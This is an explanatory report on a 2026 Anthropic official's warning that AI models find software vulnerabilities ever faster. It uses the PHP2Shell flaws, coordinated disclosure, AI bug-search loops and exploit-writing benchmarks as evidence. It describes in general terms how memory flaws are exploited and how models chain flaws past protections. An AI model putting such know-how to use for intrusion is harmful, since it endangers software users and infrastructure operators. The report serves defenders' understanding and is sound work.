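# Anthropic's October 2026 warning that AI finds software vulnerabilities ever faster

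## What did Anthropic's security official warn of in October 2026?

On 22 October 2026 Jason Clinton, deputy chief information security officer at Anthropic, wrote on the social network X that computer security had just had a bad few days, that much worse was coming, and that organisations needed to hold on for about 18 months. Anthropic is the American company that makes the Claude AI models, and Clinton's job is to protect its computers, data and models from intruders. The worry behind the post is that AI models have become very good at finding vulnerabilities, the mistakes in software that let someone make it do what its owner does not allow. That ability can help both people who repair software and people who want to break into it.

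### Two posts, two months apart

In a short post in October 2026, Clinton warned that however bad the past four days had been, things were going to get "a lot worse before they get better". Clinton said heads of security should go to their boards at once and ask for help, "not for ai, for the basics", and added that "we need to hold on for ~18 months". A day later, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) reproduced the post and the exchange that followed in *On technological fatalism and the imminent cybersecurity disaster*.

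Clinton did not list the basics. Xataka, a Spanish technology site, took them to be control over who can get into which systems, a second proof of identity besides the password, backups that work, and a clear procedure for incidents. Most security people would probably mean something similar. On that reading, the appeal to boards makes sense, because none of these measures is new and all of them need staff time and money that a board can provide.

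Clinton also did not name the events of those four days, as Xataka and Kitson (2026), in *Anthropic warns of growing cyber threat as AI discovers software vulnerabilities*, both point out. During those days, news spread of two severe flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on. Häggström took the post to be about these flaws, and it is hard to read it any other way.

The other post is from 20 August 2026. The day before, the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) had warned that attackers were preparing to break into industrial controllers, the small computers that run machinery such as pumps and turbines. Clinton responded that "the vulnerability tsunami is coming in just a few months" and that "there won't be enough time to patch critical infrastructure". (To patch software is to install an update that removes a vulnerability.) Xataka reports this more mildly, as a risk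 that time might run short, whereas Clinton wrote that it would. Clinton asked for certain networks to be isolated now, so that nobody can reach them from outside.

Kitson, writing for the Irish site TechCentral.ie on 27 October, combined the two posts under a headline that attributed the warning to Anthropic itself. In the article, Clinton predicts a wave of flaws, says water and electricity suppliers will struggle to patch in time, advises organisations to block outside access to their most sensitive networks, and expects no stability for around a year and a half. Each part has some basis in what Clinton wrote, but the year and a half comes from the October post, which doesn't mention water, electricity or patching, and the advice about isolating networks comes from the August post. The distinction matters for checking the forecasts because they cover different periods. In August, Clinton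 predicted the flood within "a few months", so around the end of 2026, while the hard period in the October post runs to the spring of 2028.

### Who was speaking, and for whom

Clinton joined Anthropic in April 2023 as its first chief information security officer, after more than a decade at Google that included running security for the Chrome browser's infrastructure. Anthropic later hired Vitaly Gudanets, who had led cybersecurity at Netflix, to take over that role, and Clinton stayed on as deputy, according to the technology news site The Stack.

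Clinton published the October post on a personal account and gave no data, so it does not count as a finding by Anthropic. The company's official position was similar, however. On 8 October, when it launched a programme to support the defenders of critical infrastructure and of open-source software (programs whose code anyone may read and reuse), Anthropic (2026) conceded that its partners had found many vulnerabilities but that this had not yet reduced the risk enough. Other firms had said similar things. In late summer, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and about 100 other companies and organisations joined Anthropic in an open letter about the shrinking time for patching, according to the security blog Schneier on Security (2026). Several of the signatories build the AI models that are shortening that time.

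One reader commented under the October post that Clinton and colleagues had created the monster and now wanted help cleaning up after it. Clinton answered yes, adding that "it was always going to be this way" and that they had tried to warn the world. Häggström found this outrageous, arguing that a company that sees a danger coming can decline to build it, and that fatalism conveniently hides that option. This complaint is about blame, and it can be entirely justified even if the forecast is right. Häggström was also bewildered about where the forecast's 18 months came from, and the post gives no reason for the number.

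In October, Clinton told security leaders to ask for money for something other than AI. This counts against another suspicion a reader might have, that Anthropic gave the warning to sell more of its AI.

### What Anthropic had advised in April

Anthropic had published a fuller version of the argument half a year earlier in *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026), a guide for security departments dated 10 April that lists Clinton among its authors. The guide came out in the same week as Project Glasswing, the programme in which Anthropic gave selected organisations its model Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws. Anthropic was keeping that model from the general public because of its hacking ability.

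The authors expected that within 24 months AI models would find vast numbers of bugs that had gone unnoticed in code, some perhaps for years, and would chain them into working attacks. They told security teams to plan for about ten times as many findings as usual. They also said that defenders who adopt the same tools can move faster too, a point missing from both posts.

Both 24 months from April 2026 and 18 months from October 2026 end in April 2028, so Clinton may simply have been counting down the same two years. If so, the period changed from the time in which the flaws would emerge in large numbers to the time until things improve. Two other forecasts from Anthropic concern when attackers' tools will become freely available. Semafor's *Anthropic co-founder* (2026) reports that in April co-founder Jack Clark said there would be open-source models from China as capable as Mythos within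 a year and a half, or by October 2027. Converge Digest's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that in June Clinton expected advanced hacking skills to reach open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's controls, in only 7 to 10 months, or by early 2027. Clinton's 18 months end instead with an improvement, which Clinton later explained by describing a future named "vulnzero", in which AI removes vulnerabilities before software is released.

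Anthropic recommended a great deal of AI in its April guide, which fits awkwardly with "not for ai, for the basics". It advised companies to scan their own code with the same kind of model an attacker would use, and told readers to do this if they did nothing else from that part of the guide. It also recommended having a model look at every security alert before a person does, and using models to draft patches, take notes during an incident and probe the company's defences from outside.

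Much of the rest is old advice with tighter deadlines. Teams should patch internet-facing programs within 24 hours of an exploit (a working method or program that uses a vulnerability to break in or cause harm) becoming available. They should keep a current list of every machine that can be reached from the internet, switch off unused ones, and rehearse for a week with five incidents instead of one. The core of the advice for small organisations without a security team doesn't involve AI. They should turn on automatic updates, have a specialist provider run their database and email, and log in with passkeys or hardware keys, which a fake website can't steal as it can a password.

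The two positions are compatible if the October warning was about what to do first, since a company that does not know which machines it owns will gain little from an AI scanner. But the guide does not endorse every familiar security measure. It warns that some, such as unusual port numbers, limits on repeated attempts, and login codes sent by text message, work only by making an attack tedious, so a program that never tires gets past them. The guide favors measures that hold no matter how long an attacker persists, such as tying credentials to a physical device and eliminating network connections altogether. A board that spent more on measures that only make attacks tedious would be following Clinton's words but not the guide's advice.

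### One flaw, from discovery to repair

The race that Clinton described has several stages, which an invented example can illustrate. Suppose that thousands of organisations use a free program, Formbox, to receive documents that people upload to their websites. A single volunteer maintains the code in the evenings. Years ago the maintainer forgot to make the program check the length of file names, so a visitor who sends an extremely long one can overwrite part of the server's memory and run commands on the server. This flaw is a vulnerability, and it is also a zero-day until the maintainer fixes it, whether or not the maintainer knows about it.

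On 4 January 2027, a researcher working with an AI model finds the mistake. At first this is only a candidate finding, a possible flaw that no person has checked. To check it, the researcher writes a small program that sends the long file name, and the server runs a command it should have refused. This program is an exploit. It proves that the flaw is real, but an attacker could use the same few lines to break into the server.

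In coordinated disclosure, the researcher tells the maintainer about a flaw in private and keeps quiet until there is a fix or a deadline passes. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), published on 16 November, cut the company's deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for all others. The new limits apply to reports from 1 January 2027 on, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). If attackers are already using a flaw, the limit is still seven days. If a maintainer does not answer, an outside coordinator becomes involved after 15 days. Under these rules the Formbox flaw becomes public on 3 February, patched or not, unless the two sides agree otherwise. Anthropic allows longer for critical infrastructure and other software that is hard to update.

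Next the maintainer triages the report, checking whether it is right, whether somebody else has already sent it, and how urgent it is. The flaw receives a CVE number, which identifies it in the public register of known vulnerabilities, and a CVSS score, which rates its severity from 0 to 10. A flaw that lets any stranger run commands on a server without a password scores near the top; the two in PHP scored 9.2. The score doesn't measure how likely an attack is. For that, Anthropic pointed its readers in April to two other aids. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, catalogues vulnerabilities that attackers are known to use, and a system named EPSS estimates daily, for each CVE, the probability of an attack within the next 30 days.

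The maintainer publishes a patch on 28 January, but thousands of servers still run the old, vulnerable version of Formbox. A web shop with automatic updates has the new version by morning. A water company that uses Formbox on a server near its pump controls wants to test the update first and waits for the planned maintenance stop on 20 April, 82 days after the patch came out.

An attacker can get ahead at nearly every stage. Someone may have found the same flaw before 4 January and told no one, or may find it between 4 and 28 January, when the researcher and the maintainer know about it but users cannot yet defend themselves. Disclosure rules like Anthropic's old one were based on the assumption that a second person was unlikely to find the flaw in that period. Anthropic gave up that assumption in November, Help Net Security reported, because it is seeing more cases in which the same vulnerability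 is found twice. It therefore shortened the deadline, but if the maintainer had needed 40 days under the new rule, the flaw would have been public for ten of them without a patch.

Publishing the patch creates a further risk, because anyone can compare the old code with the new and work out where the hole was. This is laborious for a person, but the April guide describes it as exactly the sort of mechanical analysis at which models excel, and warns that exploits can follow a patch within hours. Anthropic has until now held back the full technical details for 45 days after a patch, and will do so for 30 under the new rules, but this slows down only attackers who do not make the comparison. On 17 August 2026 GitLab, whose software programmers use to store and develop code, released patches for CVE-2026-19478, a flaw with a severity score of 9.4. Researchers saw attempts to exploit it within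 two days, according to the security training organisation SANS. Those were attempts rather than successful break-ins, but two days is far less than 82. If an intruder gets into the water company's server before 20 April, the update will fix the flaw but will not remove the intruder.

### Claims that evidence can test

Clinton gave no figures except the 18 months, so the warning needs restating before anyone can compare it with the record. The posts and the April guide can be summarized as six claims.

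1. Discovery is speeding up. The tenfold rise that Anthropic told security teams to plan for is a useful yardstick here. Candidate findings should not count towards it until a person has confirmed them.
2. Repair is not keeping pace. The evidence would be the time from report to patch and from patch to installation, along with the number of known flaws that stay open. Clinton's flat prediction in August concerned critical infrastructure only.
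3. Attackers benefit. This does not follow from the first two, because a flood of flaws does little harm if attackers leave them alone. It takes flaws exploited in the wild, that is, in real attacks, and some sign that AI had a part in them.
4. Essential services are the most exposed. One alarming case at a waterworks would not settle this. It calls for a comparison between operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment, and ordinary office systems.
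5. The basics help most. Clinton left the word open, which makes this the loosest of the six. Investigators can at least establish how intruders got in, and whether a timely update, a second login factor or an isolated network would have stopped them.
6. Relief comes in about 18 months, so around April 2028. Nobody can check that date in December 2026, only the reasons for expecting it.

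## What had happened in the days before the warning?

On Wednesday 21 October 2026, the day before Clinton wrote of four bad days, the developers of PHP released emergency patches for two vulnerabilities. They urged website owners who could not install the patches immediately to take their sites offline. PHP is free software that runs on web servers and builds pages in response to visitors' requests. According to The Korea Times' *What to know about the AI-detected security bug* (2026), about 70% of websites use it, including sites built with WordPress and Drupal, and so does the software behind Wikipedia.

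The two flaws, CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619, are jointly nicknamed PHP2Shell (a shell is a program for giving a computer commands). Either flaw could let an attacker without a password run commands on a server or read secrets from its memory. Both flaws are in PHP itself, so a website could be open to attack even if its own code had no mistakes. The problem goes back to PHP 5.4, released in 2012.

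### What was wrong in PHP

A PHP server runs worker processes that each handle one request after another. For each request, a worker takes some memory, builds the data it needs there, and clears it all at the end. Both flaws arise when something stops this routine before it finishes.

In the first, the worker runs out of memory halfway through a request. PHP then jumps straight to its clean-up code, as Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* explains. If PHP was in the middle of writing a record, the clean-up code treats the half-written record as complete, even though the unwritten part still holds whatever bytes were there before. An attacker who can influence those bytes can influence what PHP does next.

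In the second flaw, a worker that hits a fatal error may keep the memory address of the old request's data, although PHP has already released that memory for other uses. A later request to the same worker can use that address and find something else there.

The risk varied with a server's setup. Hacktron, a security company, listed confirmed takeovers through both flaws only for mod_php, a setup in which PHP runs inside the Apache web server. For PHP-FPM, another common setup, researchers had a complete working attack for the second flaw only. They based their assessment of two other setups on reading the source code.

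### From a suspicion in 2024 to an exploit in 2026

PHP's developers had seen signs of the first flaw two years earlier, according to @IT's *PHP重大脆弱性は「始まり」に過ぎない？*, a Japanese account that draws on the PHP Foundation's review of the affair. In 2024 the foundation, which pays for much of the work on the language, had outsiders audit the code. While fixing the problems they found, a developer noticed that PHP could go wrong when memory ran out. Nobody knew of a way to exploit this, so the team dealt with clearer problems first.

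Every proposed repair also risked breaking existing programs, making it easier to knock a site offline, or forcing changes to extensions that other people maintain. The security team wanted its members to agree on one option, but they didn't. The foundation later called this a structural failure in its decision-making and resources. Its only full-time employee is the director, Elizabeth Barron, who works with 14 mostly part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding*.

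On 30 July 2026 Calif, a Californian security firm, began to examine PHP at the foundation's request, as part of Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme for open-source software. Twelve days later the Calif researcher Ryan Austin reported a way to take over a server through the weakness that the developers had noticed in 2024. OpenAI's researchers pointed to the same cause on the same day. Wiz, a Google-owned security company, reported another route on 24 August, and OpenAI reported another on 18 September. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* credits Wiz with one additional flaw, but Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (2026) credits it with finding both independently.

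### What the models did and what the experts did

The two main discoveries happened in quite different ways. Calif's researchers had help from a model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Daniel Card, a security consultant, said in ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* that a human had chosen the target and built on a similar earlier bug. Calif told WIRED that the exploits came partly from AI tools and partly from human expertise. According to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*, Austin cautioned that no model finds every bug "with simple prompts".

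UA.News' *AI finds longstanding PHP vulnerability; patch released early*, which summarises reporting by TIME, recounts that an AI agent at Wiz found a flaw in PHP by accident. In early August, the researcher Sagi Tzadik had the agent check whether a known weakness in WordPress would also work against Drupal. After eight hours, the agent reported that it would not, but that it had come across a problem in PHP. Tzadik first assumed the model was wrong. Wiz's specialists then spent several days understanding how the flaw worked and reproducing it.

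People contributed a lot in both cases, but at different points. Calif's staff directed the work, while Wiz's did the questioning and checking. Once the Wiz team understood what it had found, it used models for much of the laborious work. According to its account in Mint's *Decade-old PHP bug puts websites at risk*, it used GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and its own tool Atlas to study the crashes, refine the exploit and test the patches. Qazinform's *AI uncovers critical flaws in software powering much of the web* quotes Wiz's estimate that one researcher did in a week what would previously have taken a world-class team months. Nobody tested this by repeating the work the older way, but the estimate is plausible, given that nobody at PHP found an attack in two years.

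Accounts differ on whether people could have exploited the bug without AI. Tzadik told WIRED that it had gone unaddressed because no attacker could use it, "at least, not a human one". Wiz's written statement, in Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell*, more cautiously puts the work at the edge of what human researchers could practically achieve. Tom's Hardware raises the argument that flaws only an AI can exploit were harmless before AI. But if a very good team could have exploited this one, a patient, well-funded government might have done so secretly years ago.

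People did most of the repair work. About 15 people from competing companies were in contact almost daily for several weeks. Models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos, helped them verify reports and check that exploits worked, but people judged the reports and decided on the fix. Changing the core of the language took 71 days, from 11 August to 21 October.

### The leak

The partners had planned to publish the patches on 22 October. On 20 October the two CVE numbers began to spread on social media, along with a wrong release time and a wrong severity score of 10, and the PHP project brought the release forward by a day. TechRadar's *What is PHP2Shell and what does it mean for you* reports that someone also leaked details on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers.

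Two firms that had helped or received early access then accidentally made matters worse. Calif published a video of its exploit at work. Chainguard, a security company that had been given the fix in advance, released repaired software packages before the official date, which let attackers study the fix before most users could install it. Amazon found the first of several trial exploits at around 02:00 UTC on 21 October, 12 hours before the patches came out. Reports disagree on whether these early exploits worked. IBTimes UK's *Hackers Launch Millions of Attacks as Critical PHP Flaws Threaten Websites Worldwide* describes a working one that surfaced on 20 October, whereas Root.cz's *PHP2Shell je nyní úspěšně zneužíván v reálném prostředí* reports that the samples circulating before the patches did not work.

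At least one outsider seems to have known about the flaws earlier. On 17 October someone tried to use them against one of Amazon's honeypots, which are decoy servers that security teams use to attract and record attacks. The attempt came through a commercial anonymity service. Amazon wrote that it "remains unclear how the actor acquired exploit information" (notice reproduced in Richter, 2026, *AI Found Catastrophic Vulnerabilities in PHP, Running on 70% of All Websites*). A member of the circle may have leaked the details. But Calif, OpenAI and Wiz had all found closely related flaws within a few weeks of each other, so a fourth party could have found them too.

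Early notice went to Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Cloudflare and other companies because they could shield their customers before the patch was ready. OpenAI and its partners also briefed the White House and CISA. Cloudflare (2026), which filters traffic between many websites and their visitors, had protections in place before the announcement. The Vanguard USA put the lead at about nine hours. Chainguard received the packages that it released too soon through the same early notice.

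### Attempts and shutdowns

Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, gave the best-known figures. Across the company's network, he counted thousands of attempts to exploit the flaws in the 10 hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, hundreds of thousands within two hours, and millions by that night. One automated program can make many attempts by sending the same request to site after site, so the figures show how fast attackers reacted but not how many there were. They also don't show whether any attackers got in.

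The UK's cybersecurity minister, Liz Lloyd, told parliament that the government had taken 32 of its services offline, largely as a precaution while staff installed updates. The Metropolitan Police and Dutch government services also took sites down, and parts of Wikipedia went offline. Australia's cyber agency shut the website that carried its advice on the flaws. In the United States, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis closed FRED, a public database that economists and journalists use every day.

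Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to consider taking a system offline if they could not fix it straight away, and CERT-EU, which protects the European Union's institutions, suggested cutting such systems off from public networks, according to ITPro's *Update issued for critical PHP vulnerabilities*. Clinton had asked for much the same in August for certain sensitive networks. For a public website this is a drastic remedy, because nobody can use the site while it is offline.

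Many owners had no quick alternative because nearly 73% of PHP installations were running versions that the project no longer supported. The project made an exception and published fixes for versions 7.4 to 8.1, but owners had to build these into the program themselves or wait for a supplier to do it. Censys, a company that scans the internet, first estimated that around 45.7 million of 119 million installations were vulnerable. Root.cz's *Miliony pokusů o zneužití chyby PHP2Shell, úspěšné napadení zatím nikdo nepotvrdil* reported that the number had fallen to 34.4 million by 23 October, and Tom's Hardware later gave about 29 million. All three numbers are uncertain because some suppliers repair an old version without changing its number, and 62% of the servers do not reveal their version.

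### Did anyone get in?

In the first few days, the organisations best placed to know gave answers that are hard to reconcile.

| Who | When | Statement on attacks | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 21 October | The flaws are "broadly exploited in the wild", but it is unclear whether the attempts would have worked on real systems | Hacktron |
| Patchstack, a website security firm | Week of 21 October | It has confirmed several exploitation incidents | IBTimes UK |
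| Ryan Austin of Calif | By 22 October | Exploitation does not yet look widespread | The Vanguard USA |
| PHP Foundation | By 24 October | It has seen no successful exploitation | The Vanguard USA |

Much of the conflict comes from the word "exploited". Amazon used it for attacks in progress, whether or not they worked, while the PHP Foundation meant successful attacks. On that reading, the two statements are compatible. Barron's remark that nobody had reported exploitation before the fix also fits, even though Amazon had recorded an attempt on 17 October. Patchstack's statement includes no victim or details, so it is impossible to tell whether the company meant break-ins or attempts.

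The first documented successful attacks came on 24 October. Adel Karimi, who leads detection and response at the AI search company Perplexity, had set up honeypots with a vulnerable version of PHP. Attackers ran commands on three of them, 35 times in total, according to Origo's *Milliónyi weboldalt érinthet a veszély* (2026). Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, confirmed the finding. Karimi had deliberately made these servers easy targets, so the finding proved that the attack worked outside the laboratory, but not that it would work on an ordinary website. On 27 October CISA added both flaws to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, according to Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild*.

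The security company Dream later found that Chinese hackers had broken into 25 servers in a campaign that began on 23 October, according to TechRadar's *Chinese hackers build PHP2SHELL exploit, use it to root 25 servers* (2026). The targets were Palo Alto Networks firewalls, which use PHP for their control pages. Some apparently belonged to organisations linked to the US government. The attackers combined PHP2Shell with a Linux flaw that had been public since May to take full, lasting control of a device in under 15 minutes. Dream believed that the attackers still had access when it published its findings.

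The PHP Foundation's statement was therefore out of date when WIRED published it on 24 October, though the foundation could not have known. Later reporting fits Austin's statement better. In mid-November ITPro counted millions of attempts and only a handful of confirmed break-ins, mainly at Palo Alto firewalls, and some of the experts it consulted thought the threat had been exaggerated. That view may be too optimistic. Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security firm Dvuln, told Information Age that confirmed break-ins usually come to light weeks or months later.

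Few of the attempts worked, partly because modern systems shuffle where a program keeps its code and data in memory each time it starts. An attacker has to discover the layout before using it, and most of the attack programs in circulation could not do this reliably, Yotam Perkal of Pluto Security told TechRadar (*AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix*). The security company VulnCheck got around this by using both flaws together, so the shuffling delays attackers but doesn't stop them. An attacker also needs to know the exact build of PHP on the target.

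Hacktron's *Which Models Can Exploit PHP2Shell?* tested how much AI helps with this adaptation. The company gave five models a working exploit and asked them to make it work against a copy of MediaWiki, Wikipedia's software, on an isolated server. Claude Mythos 5.1 succeeded in about three and a half hours and GPT-5.6 Sol in just over six. The three open-weight models failed. GLM 5.3 got furthest of these, running its own code on a local copy, but could not break into the remote server in more than 20 hours. The other two did not complete the first step. The models that could do the work were subject to their developers' controls, which could explain why there had been no wave of break-ins, though the test covered only one exploit and one target. Hacktron also suggests that attackers were held back because stolen data is often hard to turn into money and stealing it can lead to prison.

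### The other incidents of October

Press coverage linked Clinton's warning to other incidents that month, including spyware delivered through advertisements. TechRadar wrote of a "Black October". The label groups events with different causes, since attackers can deliver spyware through an advertisement without anyone having used AI to find a flaw.

The Hacker News' *PHP Warns of Another Unpatched RCE Risk* (2026) reports that PHP's developers warned of another serious flaw on 23 October, two days after the emergency release. The flaw, CVE-2026-115560, was still present in fully patched versions but affected only sites with an unusual combination of settings and code. Hacktron pointed to several other recent exploits, including ones for Chrome and GitLab, and noted that nearly all had come from researchers with access to the strongest models. These exploits fit better with PHP2Shell than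 the advertisements do.

### How far the episode bears out the warning

When Clinton wrote on 22 October, nobody had publicly documented a victim of PHP2Shell. The four days had been bad because people had to patch through the night and public services went offline as a precaution. Clinton did not say whether the forecast that things would get a lot worse meant more weeks like this or weeks in which the attacks succeed.

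The episode is good evidence for what the warning said about discovery. AI helped turn a suspicion that developers had set aside for two years into a working exploit in 12 days, and other teams reached closely related results that same summer. OpenAI wrote that it had already found several other significant flaws and expected such discoveries "to increase sharply in the coming months". But this pair of flaws became famous because it was exceptional, so it can't show how fast AI is finding flaws in general.

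The evidence on repair suggests that AI was not solely to blame for the delay. PHP lost two years to indecision and a shortage of staff before any model was involved. Once the exploit existed, the repair still took 71 days, even with some of the world's largest technology companies helping. If Anthropic's new 30-day limit for serious flaws had applied, it would have run out on 10 September, nearly six weeks before the patch, unless the parties had agreed on an extension.

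The only substantial break-ins known by mid-November relied little on AI. Dream found Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, on the hackers' systems, along with an attack tool that ran on Chinese models, but concluded that the hackers had not fully automated the operation. They got in through a firewall that ran outdated software and had a control page that, in Dream's words, "should never have been exposed to the internet". The break-ins are a good argument for Clinton's basics, but they are not evidence for or against the date of April 2028, and they involved office networks rather than pumps or power stations.

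Similar cases soon followed PHP2Shell. On 18 November 2026 Cloudflare published filters against a critical memory flaw in Java, another language that many servers depend on. Two days later it published filters against a flaw that let attackers corrupt memory in common Ruby web applications without logging in.

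## How do AI models find flaws in software?

Claude Mythos Preview's ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities came from general progress in programming, reasoning and working without supervision, rather than from training specifically for those tasks. That is the explanation given in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the technical account that Anthropic published when it announced the model. The account describes a fairly simple method for searching a program.

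### The search loop

The researchers put the program and its source code, the text that programmers write, in a sealed-off environment without internet access. They start the model as an agent, which means that it can run commands and act on the results, and ask it in a single paragraph to find a vulnerability. The model then repeats a cycle:

1. It reads the code and looks for an assumption that might fail, for example that nobody will ever send a file name longer than the space reserved for it.
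2. It runs the program with an input that ought to break the assumption.
3. If nothing goes wrong, it drops the idea or refines it, sometimes after changing the program to display what is happening inside.
4. It finishes by stating that it found nothing or by writing a report, with a demonstration that other people can repeat.

In the first step, models get their ideas in much the same ways as human experts. Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6, the model before Mythos Preview, looked through past fixes for similar mistakes that programmers had left elsewhere, or studied a piece of code to work out which input would break it.

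The model first rates every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting bug. Many copies of the model then work as agents at the same time, each starting from a different file so that they do not all report the same bug. These agents begin with the files rated 5, such as code that handles data from the internet. Another agent then reads each report and judges whether the flaw is real and important. People check the reports of the most serious flaws before Anthropic sends them out.

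Carlini and colleagues ran this search about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for less than $20,000 in total. It produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that let an outsider crash a machine over the network. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it.

Running the program matters because models also report flaws that don't exist. A tool named AddressSanitizer confirms mistakes in handling memory by detecting when a program touches memory it should not. Opus 4.6 reported 112 such bugs to Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, and all were real. Other kinds of mistake are harder to confirm. In Calif's *MAD Bugs*, a researcher asked Claude how an attacker could have run code through a certain program and got back five plausible bugs, but all five needed unusual settings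 or the user's explicit approval. Claude then reported seven more as confirmed, three of them critical, and the sceptical researcher told it to build working demonstrations.

The people who receive such reports noticed an improvement in early 2026. According to InfoQ (2026), Willy Tarreau, who helps maintain the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), said that the kernel's security list had gone from two or three reports a week to between five and ten a day, and that most were now correct.

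### What fuzzing misses

Before language models, the main automatic way to find such flaws was fuzzing. A fuzzer feeds a program millions of random or slightly altered inputs and records the ones that crash it. Fuzzing costs little to run, can continue day and night, and has found many bugs. But a fuzzer uses little information about what the program is for, so it can easily miss a mistake that only a very particular input triggers.

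FFmpeg, a free program that many services use to process video, had a flaw of this kind. It divides each picture in a video into slices and keeps a table of which slice each small block belongs to. In that table, the number 65,535 marks a block that belongs to no slice. But the program can count slices past that number, so in a picture with 65,536 slices, one slice is also numbered 65,535. FFmpeg then treats an empty position as part of that slice and writes outside the memory it is allowed to use.

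Ordinary video has only a handful of slices per picture, and random changes to an ordinary file are very unlikely to produce 65,536 of them. Automated tools had hit the faulty code five million times without catching the problem, according to Anthropic's announcement, which Tom's Hardware quotes. Human reviewers had also missed it since 2010, although someone reading the code could notice that the two number ranges do not match. Mythos Preview found the flaw, but Carlini and colleagues doubted that anyone could easily turn it into a working attack. The example therefore shows a model's advantage over fuzzing without showing much danger.

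Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a more systematic comparison from December 2026, which used 21 known logic bugs. In a logic bug, a program breaks one of its own rules without necessarily crashing, as when a login page lets in someone with the wrong password. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 the unrepaired code and had it try four methods. The model found 11 of the bugs by reading and testing the code as described above, and eight by arguing step by step that the code was correct and seeing where the argument failed. Fuzzing with the model's help found none, and neither did symbolic execution, which works out mathematically which inputs lead to which part of a program.

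When the researchers told the model which rule each program was supposed to follow, the first method found 20 bugs and the second found all 21, while fuzzing found one. So most of the difficulty was in working out what the program was meant to do. Fuzzers mainly look for crashes, so the test suits them badly and doesn't show that they are obsolete.

### Three different abilities

Finding a flaw, exploiting it and breaking into an organisation are different skills, though news reports often treat them as one. In the invented program Formbox, finding the flaw means noticing that the program never checks the length of a file name. Crashing the program in a demonstration proves that the mistake is real, but does not yet give an attacker control.

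To exploit the flaw, someone has to turn the crash into something useful, such as running a chosen command. Modern systems make this difficult by shuffling the layout of memory, which helped stop most PHP2Shell attempts, and by confining risky parts of a program to a sandbox, which has little access to the rest of the computer. An attacker therefore often needs a chain of flaws, perhaps one that reveals where things are in memory, another that changes them, and a third that escapes the sandbox.

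Even a good exploit only gets the attacker onto the water company's web server. The attacker must still move from one machine to the next to reach the pumps. Anthropic acknowledges that finding targets, delivering an exploit and evading detection also take time and resources, but writes that exploit development was historically the step most held back by a shortage of experts.

### Results on finding flaws

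In October 2025, The Decoder's *Reasoning models like Claude Sonnet 4.5 are getting better* reported that Claude Sonnet 4 found new vulnerabilities about 2% of the time and Sonnet 4.5 about 5%. With repeated attempts, Sonnet 4.5 found new ones in more than a third of the projects, so some of these systems' success at finding flaws comes from running them many times.

By early 2026 Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 flaws in open-source programs. Anthropic gave it standard tools but no special instructions and had people confirm the results, VentureBeat reports. Mozilla then fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 that Mythos Preview had helped find, over ten times as many as Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 148, according to Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws*. Opus 4.6 therefore found at most 27 in that release. It had sent Mozilla 112 real bugs, but most of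 these were presumably not security flaws or belonged to other releases. Part of the tenfold rise may come from searching longer with Mythos Preview, so it doesn't mean the model is ten times as good.

The improvement was much smaller on CyberGym, a benchmark in which models reproduce known vulnerabilities. Opus 4.6 scored 66.6% and Mythos Preview scored 83.1%, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Opus 4.6 already solved two thirds of the tasks, which left less room for improvement.

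The 21 logic bugs allow a fairer comparison because every model got the same task. Sonnet 4.5 found one bug, Opus 4.5 found five and Mythos 5.2, a later model, found 15. But some of the newer models may have memorised the bugs from their training data. When asked about the bugs without seeing the code, Opus 5 and later models recalled at least eight of the ten that had become public by the end of 2024. Later models still did better on the nine bugs that no model recognised, though this is a very small sample: Sonnet 4.5 found none of them, Opus 4.5 found one and Mythos 5.2 found five.

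Results also depend on how people organise the search. A researcher writing for APNIC (2026), which manages internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, reports replicating findings like those of Mythos Preview with ordinary commercial models and a better system for directing them. Finding a flaw again is easier when one knows there is something to find, but the result is a reason not to credit everything to the newest model.

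### Results on writing exploits

The largest change from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was in writing exploits. Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to write exploits for the Firefox vulnerabilities it had found. It succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000. In a repeat of the experiment, Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times, a rate of 72.4%, and partly succeeded in another 29 attempts.

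The 72.4% figure means that Mythos Preview could usually do one difficult part of an attack when the testers had removed some of the obstacles, not that it could break into that share of Firefox users' computers. The models did not have to find the flaws, which had since been fixed. They attacked a test version of Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part that runs the small programs in web pages, without the browser's process sandbox or several other protections. The 181 successes are successful attempts, and many must have used the same flaws, because Opus 4.6 had reported only 112 bugs.

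*Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's results on two later benchmarks that outside researchers built.

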